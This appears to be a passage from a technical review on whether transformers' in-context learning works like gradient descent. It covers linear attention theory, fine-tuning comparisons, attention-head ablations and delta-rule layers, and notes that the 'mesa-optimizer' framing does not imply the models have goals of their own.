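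The linear span of the pretraining tasks seems to matter more than their exact distribution, as it did for linear attention. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of In-Context Learning* trains a GPT-2 model on functions of one variable built from cosines. A model trained only on multiples of cos(πx) became less accurate as the test functions contained more of cos(2πx) and cos(3πx). In another setting, the test functions lay within the span of the training functions, and the error was negligible even for combinations with zero probability in pretraining.

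### How much of the attention layer has to be trained

Abedsoltan, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Scaling versus Task-Scaling in In-Context Learning*, simplified a GPT by fixing all key, query and value matrices to the identity and replacing the softmax with a simpler normalisation of the attention scores. Training adjusts only the projection after each attention step and a reduced feed-forward part. This model performed about as well as GPT-2-style transformers on linear regression with one or two noise levels, sparse linear functions, small neural networks and decision trees.

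The best version had eight layers, so the result doesn't show that one block can match GPT-2. A one-layer version also became more accurate with longer prompts on the tasks tested, but Abedsoltan and colleagues found that one-layer transformers used both examples and pretraining tasks less efficiently than deep ones.

Two features of the experiment make it less surprising that fixed attention matrices work. First, the inputs vary equally in all directions, so the best P for a linear layer is a multiple of the identity. Second, the network is deep, so the trained parts of one layer change the tokens that the next layer compares, and the later scores therefore depend on training. With strongly correlated inputs, one layer with fixed matrices would probably do worse.

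The same paper separates the benefit of more pretraining tasks from the benefit of more examples per prompt. A plain feed-forward network that received the whole prompt as one long vector improved with more tasks but not with more examples. A network that received only the output of a fixed attention step, such as the one-step gradient prediction, improved with more examples but not with more tasks. A network that received both inputs improved with both. Fixed attention can thus pool the examples in a prompt, while trained weights capture what the tasks have in common.

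The simplified model also handled context lengths absent from training, at least on the neural-network task, where GPT-2 did not. It has no positional encodings, which fits the explanation that untrained positions cause the jump in error on long prompts.

### Transformers as learned optimisers

Von Oswald and colleagues call transformers that learn in this way "mesa-optimizers". The term, from 2019 work by Hubinger and colleagues, refers to an optimiser that arises inside a network trained by another optimiser, called the base optimiser. Here, the base optimiser is the gradient descent that adjusts the transformer's weights in pretraining. The inner optimiser is the gradient step that the fixed weights perform on the examples in a prompt.

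*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the idea to next-token prediction. It hypothesizes that the network builds a small model of each sequence, with parameters Φ_t that change as tokens arrive. At every position, the network would use gradient information to lower this model's error on the tokens so far, then use the model to predict the next token. The paper also shows that linear transformers trained on sequences can, in theory, perform this calculation.

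The original claim rests partly on the matching losses and matrices of single layers. Von Oswald and colleagues also compared how strongly each prediction changes when the query changes, which reveals the implicit weight vector. They then applied a trained layer several times, with its steps scaled to 0.75 of their size. The loss kept falling exactly as it did under repeated gradient descent, although the layer had been trained for only one application. These results are strong evidence that linear attention performs gradient descent on regression problems. The evidence for deep softmax transformers mostly concerns outputs, and the layer-by-layer results better fit a method faster than plain gradient descent.

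Nothing in these experiments supports the idea that the models have aims of their own, though the word "optimizer" can suggest it. The inner objective is the squared error on the examples in one prompt. The calculation starts over with each prompt, leaves the weights unchanged, and doesn't use any outcome outside the prompt. A single linear layer computes its prediction with one fixed formula, without searching for a solution. A model could perform optimization steps without having a goal that persists across prompts, and regression experiments can't show whether large language models have such goals.

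## Tests on pretrained language models

The networks in the previous sections were mostly trained on prompts made of small, well-defined problems. Language models are pretrained on ordinary text, so the theory describes them only if this pretraining leads to a similar computation.

### Two claims about gradient descent

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish two claims. The weaker claim is that, for a given task, there are some weights for which a transformer's in-context learning is the same algorithm as gradient descent. The stronger claim is that the two are equivalent for any weights that pretraining on text produces, and for any well-defined task.

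The one-layer theorems support the weaker claim, and the convergence proofs also show that training can find such weights. But these proofs assume pretraining prompts of the same kind as the test prompts. Shen and colleagues consider this unrealistic because it restricts training to the family of tasks under test and produces models whose input is always a series of labelled examples followed by a query. A text corpus does not consist of such sequences, and researchers are still studying how its contents give rise to in-context learning.

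Shen and colleagues concede that the stronger claim may go too far. A version limited to certain tasks or numbers of examples would be more reasonable, but they found it unclear what those limits should be.

### Zeros in the weight matrices

Von Oswald and colleagues built key and query matrices by hand that copy a token's input and discard its label, so nearly all the entries are zero. Shen and colleagues calculated how many zeros this design would require in LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights and token vectors of 4,096 entries. If the input and the label each take up 4,096 entries, a key matrix has 8,192² entries, or about 67 million, and only 4,096 of them are nonzero, so more than 99.99% would have to be zero. The value matrix would need about 75% zeros. LLaMA's matrices had far fewer zeros, even when the researchers counted every weight below a small threshold as zero.

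The number of zeros depends on the choice of coordinates, however. In one input dimension, the hand-built key matrix for a token (x, y) has a 1 in the top-left corner and three zeros. Suppose a model stores the same token as (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. The matrix that does the same job is then

```
⎡ 0.5   0.5 ⎤
⎣ 0.5   0.5 ⎦
```

Rotating the coordinates can remove every zero from the hand-built matrices while leaving the scores exactly the same. There is no obvious reason why a language model would keep inputs and labels in separate entries, so the test rules out the literal hand-built matrices but not equivalent ones. Rank would be a better quantity to test because rotation doesn't change it. The hand-built key matrix has a rank equal to half its number of rows.

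Shen and colleagues also object that the hand-built projection matrix contains the factor η/N, which depends on the number of examples and becomes infinite when there are none. This objection also concerns the literal construction. Most layers in the theory instead divide by the number of examples in the attention formula, and softmax normalises its weights automatically.

Their last objection to the hand-built weights comes from saved training checkpoints of GPT-J, another language model. Over part of training, GPT-J's accuracy at sorting AGNews articles by topic in context hardly changed, while its weights kept changing. They conclude that a whole family of weights supports in-context learning, so a proof for a single choice of weights is not enough. But the gradient-step solution is also a family, because rescaling W_PV against W_KQ, or rotating the coordinates throughout the network,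 changes the weights but not the predictions. The checkpoints don't show whether GPT-J's weights moved within such a family.

### The order of the examples

If in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, reordering the examples must affect both in the same way. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all examples, so their order makes no difference. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight AGNews examples in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied with the order.

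This sensitivity to order rules out an exact match with any method that treats the examples as an unordered set, including least squares, ridge regression and full-batch gradient descent, whether on the model's own weights or on a small regression inside it. The result is unsurprising, because the causal mask makes such a model sensitive to order whichever algorithm it approximates.

Some forms of gradient descent also depend on the order of the examples, including the online descent that Ding and colleagues found under a causal mask. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) respond similarly to the order argument in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*. They argue that applying gradient descent to one example at a time easily removes the discrepancy.

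Shen and colleagues tested two order-dependent methods, stochastic gradient descent and Adam, and found in-context learning significantly more sensitive to order than either. This makes the strong claim less plausible. But how much order affects such methods depends on the step size. Ding and colleagues' online descent takes steps large enough to fit the newest example exactly, so it can be much more sensitive to order than fine-tuning a language model with small steps.

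### Comparing prompts with fine-tuning

A more direct test compares a model given examples in its prompt with the same model fine-tuned on those examples. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) did this first, in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, and concluded that in-context learning is a form of implicit fine-tuning.

Their argument begins with a linear layer whose weights W₀ have been changed by gradient descent. Each training input xᵢ adds a matrix eᵢxᵢᵀ to the weights, where eᵢ is the error signal from that example multiplied by the negative learning rate. For a new input x, the layer computes

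(W₀ + Σᵢ eᵢxᵢᵀ) x = W₀x + Σᵢ eᵢ (xᵢ·x).

The last sum is linear attention with keys xᵢ and values eᵢ. Conversely, one can read a linear attention layer with keys kᵢ and values vᵢ as a layer whose weights the prompt has changed by Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ. Dai and colleagues therefore call the values "meta-gradients". For softmax attention this reading is only an approximation. Even without the softmax, the algebra works for any values, whether or not they are errors. The values in the hand-built layer of von Oswald and colleagues are errors, but it takes experiments to find out whether those in a language model are too.

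To test the idea, Dai and colleagues used two GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, six text-classification datasets and up to 32 examples. They compared in-context learning with fine-tuning only the key and value matrices, in one pass through the same examples in the same order. In-context learning was also right on 86% of the test items that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. Part of this overlap reflects in-context learning's good overall accuracy. On the sentiment dataset SST-2, the overlap for the smaller model was 91.8%, and in-context learning was right on 92.7% of all items.

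They also compared the changes that in-context learning and fine-tuning made inside the network. The cosine similarity between the two methods' changes to the attention layers' outputs averaged 0.19 in one model and 0.23 in the other, compared with almost zero for random changes. Raw attention scores under in-context learning were closer to those after fine-tuning than to those before it.

Deutch and colleagues found problems with these measures. Dai and colleagues scaled the attention outputs to length one before subtracting them, which makes unrelated changes look similar. For example, let z be the original output, and let r and r′ be two random changes perpendicular to z and to each other, each with a squared length of 3‖z‖². The changed outputs, z + r and z + r′, both have length 2‖z‖. After scaling, the two differences point along r − z and r′ − z, and the cosine between them is ‖z‖²/(4‖z‖²)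 = 0.25. Random changes of this size would therefore score higher than the trained models did. Without the scaling, the average similarity in the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10.

They also added an untrained model as a baseline. It can't learn in context, so any similarity it shows can't come from a learned algorithm. The table shows their corrected scores, averaged over five of the datasets.

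| Similarity between in-context learning and fine-tuning | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in attention outputs | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Changes in attention scores | 0.22 | 0.15 |

Deutch and colleagues say that untrained models score at least as well as trained ones. This holds for the attention outputs, but on the attention scores the trained model had a higher average, mostly because of two datasets. Training may therefore produce some resemblance to fine-tuning, though the evidence for this is weak.

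They point to a structural reason for the poor match. In a forward pass, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas in fine-tuning, the gradient for a layer also depends on all the layers after it. To remove this dependence, they devised a variant of gradient descent that turns each layer's output directly into a next-word prediction and updates the layer using that prediction's error. The variant's average similarity to in-context learning was higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning, at 0.17 against 0.10 for attention outputs and 0.34 against 0.27 for attention scores. These values are still low, and the improvement may have other causes, such as the variant's larger updates.

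Shen and colleagues instead compared the outputs of in-context learning and fine-tuning. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B for 200 passes on one to eight examples from each of four datasets and looked at the ten most probable next tokens. These lists were much more similar between two prompts with the same examples in different orders than between a prompt and a fine-tuned model. With eight examples, fine-tuning reached accuracies between 36% and 49%. It needed 512 examples to reach 65% to 75%, roughly what in-context learning achieved with a few.

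One of their control experiments weakens the comparison of outputs. Versions of the model fine-tuned with different learning rates or training lengths also mostly had little overlap in their outputs. By this measure, fine-tuning at one learning rate would not be equivalent to fine-tuning at another.

A larger difficulty is that "gradient descent" has two meanings in this debate, as Deutch and colleagues emphasise. Dai and colleagues mean gradient descent on the language model's own weights, whereas in the one-layer theory it is a step on the small regression problem in the prompt. Shen and colleagues tried to cover the second meaning by fine-tuning only the value matrix of a single layer. But that matrix has about 17 million entries in LLaMA-7B, and they trained it on a language-modelling loss, which is very different from taking one step on a squared error. They acknowledge that they couldn't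 search all the parts of the network where an inner model might be.

The experiments are good evidence that in-context learning doesn't closely resemble fine-tuning the model itself, but they barely test whether a language model solves small regression problems internally.

### Context as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, connect context and weights in a way that needs no assumptions about the task or the type of attention. In their simplest version, a block consists of an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention output for the query without any context, and let a + δ be the output with the context. Define

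ΔW = Wδaᵀ / ‖a‖².

Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², it follows that

(W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ).

The block therefore gives the same output with weights W and the context as it does with weights W + ΔW and no context. The matrix ΔW has rank one because it is a column times a row, and it is the smallest change, measured by the Frobenius norm, that reproduces the MLP's input exactly. The only condition is that a is not zero. Blocks that add their input to their output also need a change to a bias vector. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the sequence and to more realistic blocks with layer normalisation.

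The derivation works for any two vectors a and a + δ, so the equation holds even for a network with random weights, a prompt without a task, or a context that makes the answer worse. It therefore doesn't prove that the prompt trains the network, and it can't distinguish networks that perform gradient descent from those that don't.

The change also depends on the query, unlike ordinary training. Suppose W is the identity and the context changes the attention output for one query from (1, 0) to (1, 2), and for another from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The two weight changes are

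```
⎡ 0   0 ⎤   and   ⎡ 0   1 ⎤
⎣ 2   0 ⎦         ⎣ 0   0 ⎦
```

Applying the first change to the second query gives (0, 1), the same result as with no context. Dherin and colleagues also fit a single change that works approximately for many queries. In a one-layer transformer trained on regression, this change became accurate on new queries as they fit it to more queries, up to 100.

Dherin and colleagues also show that adding the prompt's tokens one at a time produces a sequence of weight changes that has the form of gradient descent. Any sequence of weight changes can be written this way too. If the weights go from W to W + G, the linear loss −tr(GᵀW)/h has the gradient −G/h, and one step of size h produces exactly this change. Even a random walk can be written as gradient descent if the loss may change at every step. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that the gradient form is purely algebraic.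 For them, the informative part is G, which measures how each additional token affects the attention output.

Their experiments provide evidence the identity cannot supply on its own. In transformers trained on linear regression, the implicit changes lowered the test loss much as explicit fine-tuning did, and pointed in similar directions. With a recurrent network in place of attention, the identity still held, but the implicit changes did not stabilize as the prompt grew. For a linear attention layer with suitable weights, the implicit change reduces to a gradient descent step on the squared error. These results all concern regression, and Innocenti and Achour leave tests on models trained on language to future work.

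### Heads that carry the task

Researchers also disable parts of a language model to see which ones in-context learning depends on. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that the simple copying done by induction heads plays a major role in in-context learning in general, in both large and small models. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads with a different role. On prompts with several examples, these heads attend most strongly to the examples' answers, and their outputs contain a compact representation of the task, called a function vector. Some of these heads are not induction heads, since they don't show the typical copying pattern on repeated random text.

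Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find the heads that carry a task representation, they:

1. recorded each head's average output over many prompts for one task;
2. shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task;
3. replaced one head's output with its recorded average and measured how much more probable the correct answer became.

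They identified induction heads by their attention on repeated random sequences. The top 2% of heads by each measure hardly overlapped, and in seven of the 12 models did not overlap at all. However, heads that scored high on one measure typically scored around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other.

This correlation matters for the main experiment, in which Yin and Steinhardt disabled up to 20% of the heads by replacing their outputs with an average. Disabling induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads reduced accuracy on ten-example prompts no more than disabling random heads did, at least in models with more than a billion weights. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the strongest induction heads reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

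The earlier work reached a different conclusion partly because it measured in-context learning as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million weights, disabling induction heads affected this difference more than disabling function-vector heads did. A long text offers many opportunities for copying, which may have little to do with learning a task from ten examples.

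Induction heads may still help models develop function-vector heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and Yin and Steinhardt found no case of the reverse. They speculate that the simpler mechanism makes the more complex one easier to learn.

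Function vectors suggest that language models are organised differently from the model in the one-layer theory. The recorded average comes from prompts with many different queries, yet adding it to the network still restores performance on the task. In a single linear attention layer, the same average would be useless, because the layer's output is an estimate of w·x_query, which averages to zero over queries with mean zero. The heads in language models appear to pass on a representation of the task that later layers apply to the query. It is unclear whether the model forms this representation by estimating the task from the examples, as in regression, or by recognising a task learned in pretraining.

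### Prompts with wrong labels

Changing the labels in a prompt can help distinguish these possibilities. If a fraction p of the labels in a regression prompt is random with mean zero, the average g of the products yᵢxᵢ approaches (1 − p)Λw as the prompt gets longer. A linear attention layer's prediction is then multiplied by 1 − p, so it tends to zero when all the labels are random.

Language models can behave very differently from models in the regression setup. According to Dherin and colleagues, Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in prompts with random ones and found that performance did not fall dramatically. This suggests that the examples mainly help a model to retrieve an ability it acquired in pretraining. For instance, a prompt full of film reviews suggests that the task is to judge sentiment, even if the labels are random. The regression setup excludes such clues by design,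 since the inputs have the same distribution for every task and carry no information about w.

Later results limit this conclusion. According to Dherin and colleagues, Wei and colleagues found that the effect depends on model size and that larger models begin to learn from switched labels. Yin and Steinhardt's experiments also show that labels matter on many tasks. Shuffling the answers lowered accuracy, and adding the function vector recovered most of the loss in most of their models. Many of their tasks map one word to another, such as a country to its capital, and in these tasks the inputs alone may reveal less about the task.

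Prior knowledge can also make a model look better at learning than it is. *The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of language models applied to structured data, cites work by Bordt and colleagues in which some apparently strong few-shot results on tables could not be distinguished from memorisation of the benchmarks. Regression experiments avoid this problem because every prompt has a new w.

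### Prompts with scored answers

In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (July 2026), Kaneko and Baldwin applied the approach of von Oswald and colleagues to a different kind of prompt, then looked for the predicted mechanism in pretrained models. Each prompt contains several earlier outputs for the same input, their numerical scores, and an instruction to produce an output with a higher score.

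They first construct a linear attention layer by hand. If yᵢ is the vector for an output and rᵢ its score, the key and query matrices read only the score and the value matrix reads only the output. The layer then changes the query's vector from h to

h + (η/N) Σᵢ rᵢyᵢ.

This update resembles REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm that raises the probability of each output in proportion to its score. The two updates are identical only if the scores have mean zero and the model's output matrix is the identity. Kaneko and Baldwin therefore describe a structural analogy and don't claim that language models contain these exact weights.

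The researchers tested five open models from the Llama 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families, with eight scored outputs per prompt. On the reading benchmark DROP and the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the rank correlation between an output's score and the change in its log-probability was between 0.49 and 0.74. The correlation vanished when they shuffled the scores and left the outputs in place, so the models used the scores and did not just recognise good outputs.

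The effect depends on a small group of heads. In Llama 3 8B, the key–query products of 12 of the 256 heads listed had a rank correlation above 0.6 with the scores. Across the five models, multiplying the outputs of such heads by 1.5 strengthened the link between scores and probabilities by 15% to 23%, and halving the outputs weakened it by 31% to 42%. The same interventions on random heads changed it by less than 5%. These interventions are stronger evidence than a similarity score because they show that the heads contribute to the behaviour.

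The evidence that the models follow a policy gradient is weaker. In every combination of model and task, the changes in probability had a cosine similarity of more than 0.45 with the changes after one REINFORCE step. But many procedures that favour high-scoring outputs would produce changes in a similar direction, and the prompt asks for a higher score. Kaneko and Baldwin observed that the change per output shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as their formula predicts, but any method that averages over N outputs could show the same pattern. Their results support score-weighted attention in pretrained models, which is one part of the construction, but do not establish which learning rule the models follow.

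### Linear attention in real-world models

Linear attention is now used in practice as well as in theory. According to *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*, recent versions add gates and delta-rule updates to improve the layer's memory.

A causal linear attention layer can store everything it needs from earlier tokens in one matrix F. Each new token adds the product of its value and key,

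F_t = F_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ,

and the layer's output is F_t times the current query vector. The reading of attention as a weight change by Dai and colleagues is exact here, since the prompt's effect really is a matrix that multiplies the query vector. The delta rule first checks what the matrix already returns for the new key and stores only the difference:

F_t = F_{t−1} + β_t (v_t − F_{t−1}k_t) k_tᵀ.

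This is a gradient step of size β_t on the squared error ½‖Fk_t − v_t‖². If the keys are the inputs, the values are the labels and β_t = 1/‖x_t‖², it is the online gradient descent that Ding and colleagues obtained from a deep stack of causal layers. One delta-rule layer therefore reaches the correct vector in the earlier three-example prompt, whereas a single plain gradient step does not. A gate multiplies the old matrix by a factor below one, so earlier tokens have less and less influence.

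Delta-rule layers therefore perform gradient descent by design, whatever their weights. The inner problem is to recall a token's value from its key, and pretraining determines what the keys and values represent. Solving that problem helps with the task in a prompt only if the keys encode something like the examples' inputs and the values encode something like their labels.

Real models with such layers still differ from the one-layer theory in several ways:

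- A question and its answer occupy different tokens, so earlier layers have to combine them first.
- The keys and values come from learned features that have passed through other layers and MLPs, so they needn't resemble Gaussian inputs with linear labels.
- The weights come from next-token prediction on text, and the convergence proofs for regression prompts don't cover this kind of training.
- Gates and the causal mask make the result depend on the order of the examples, whereas the basic one-layer formula gives the same prediction for every order.

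The tests above on LLaMA, GPT, Pythia, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 used models with softmax attention, so their results about heads, order and fine-tuning may not hold for models built from these newer layers.
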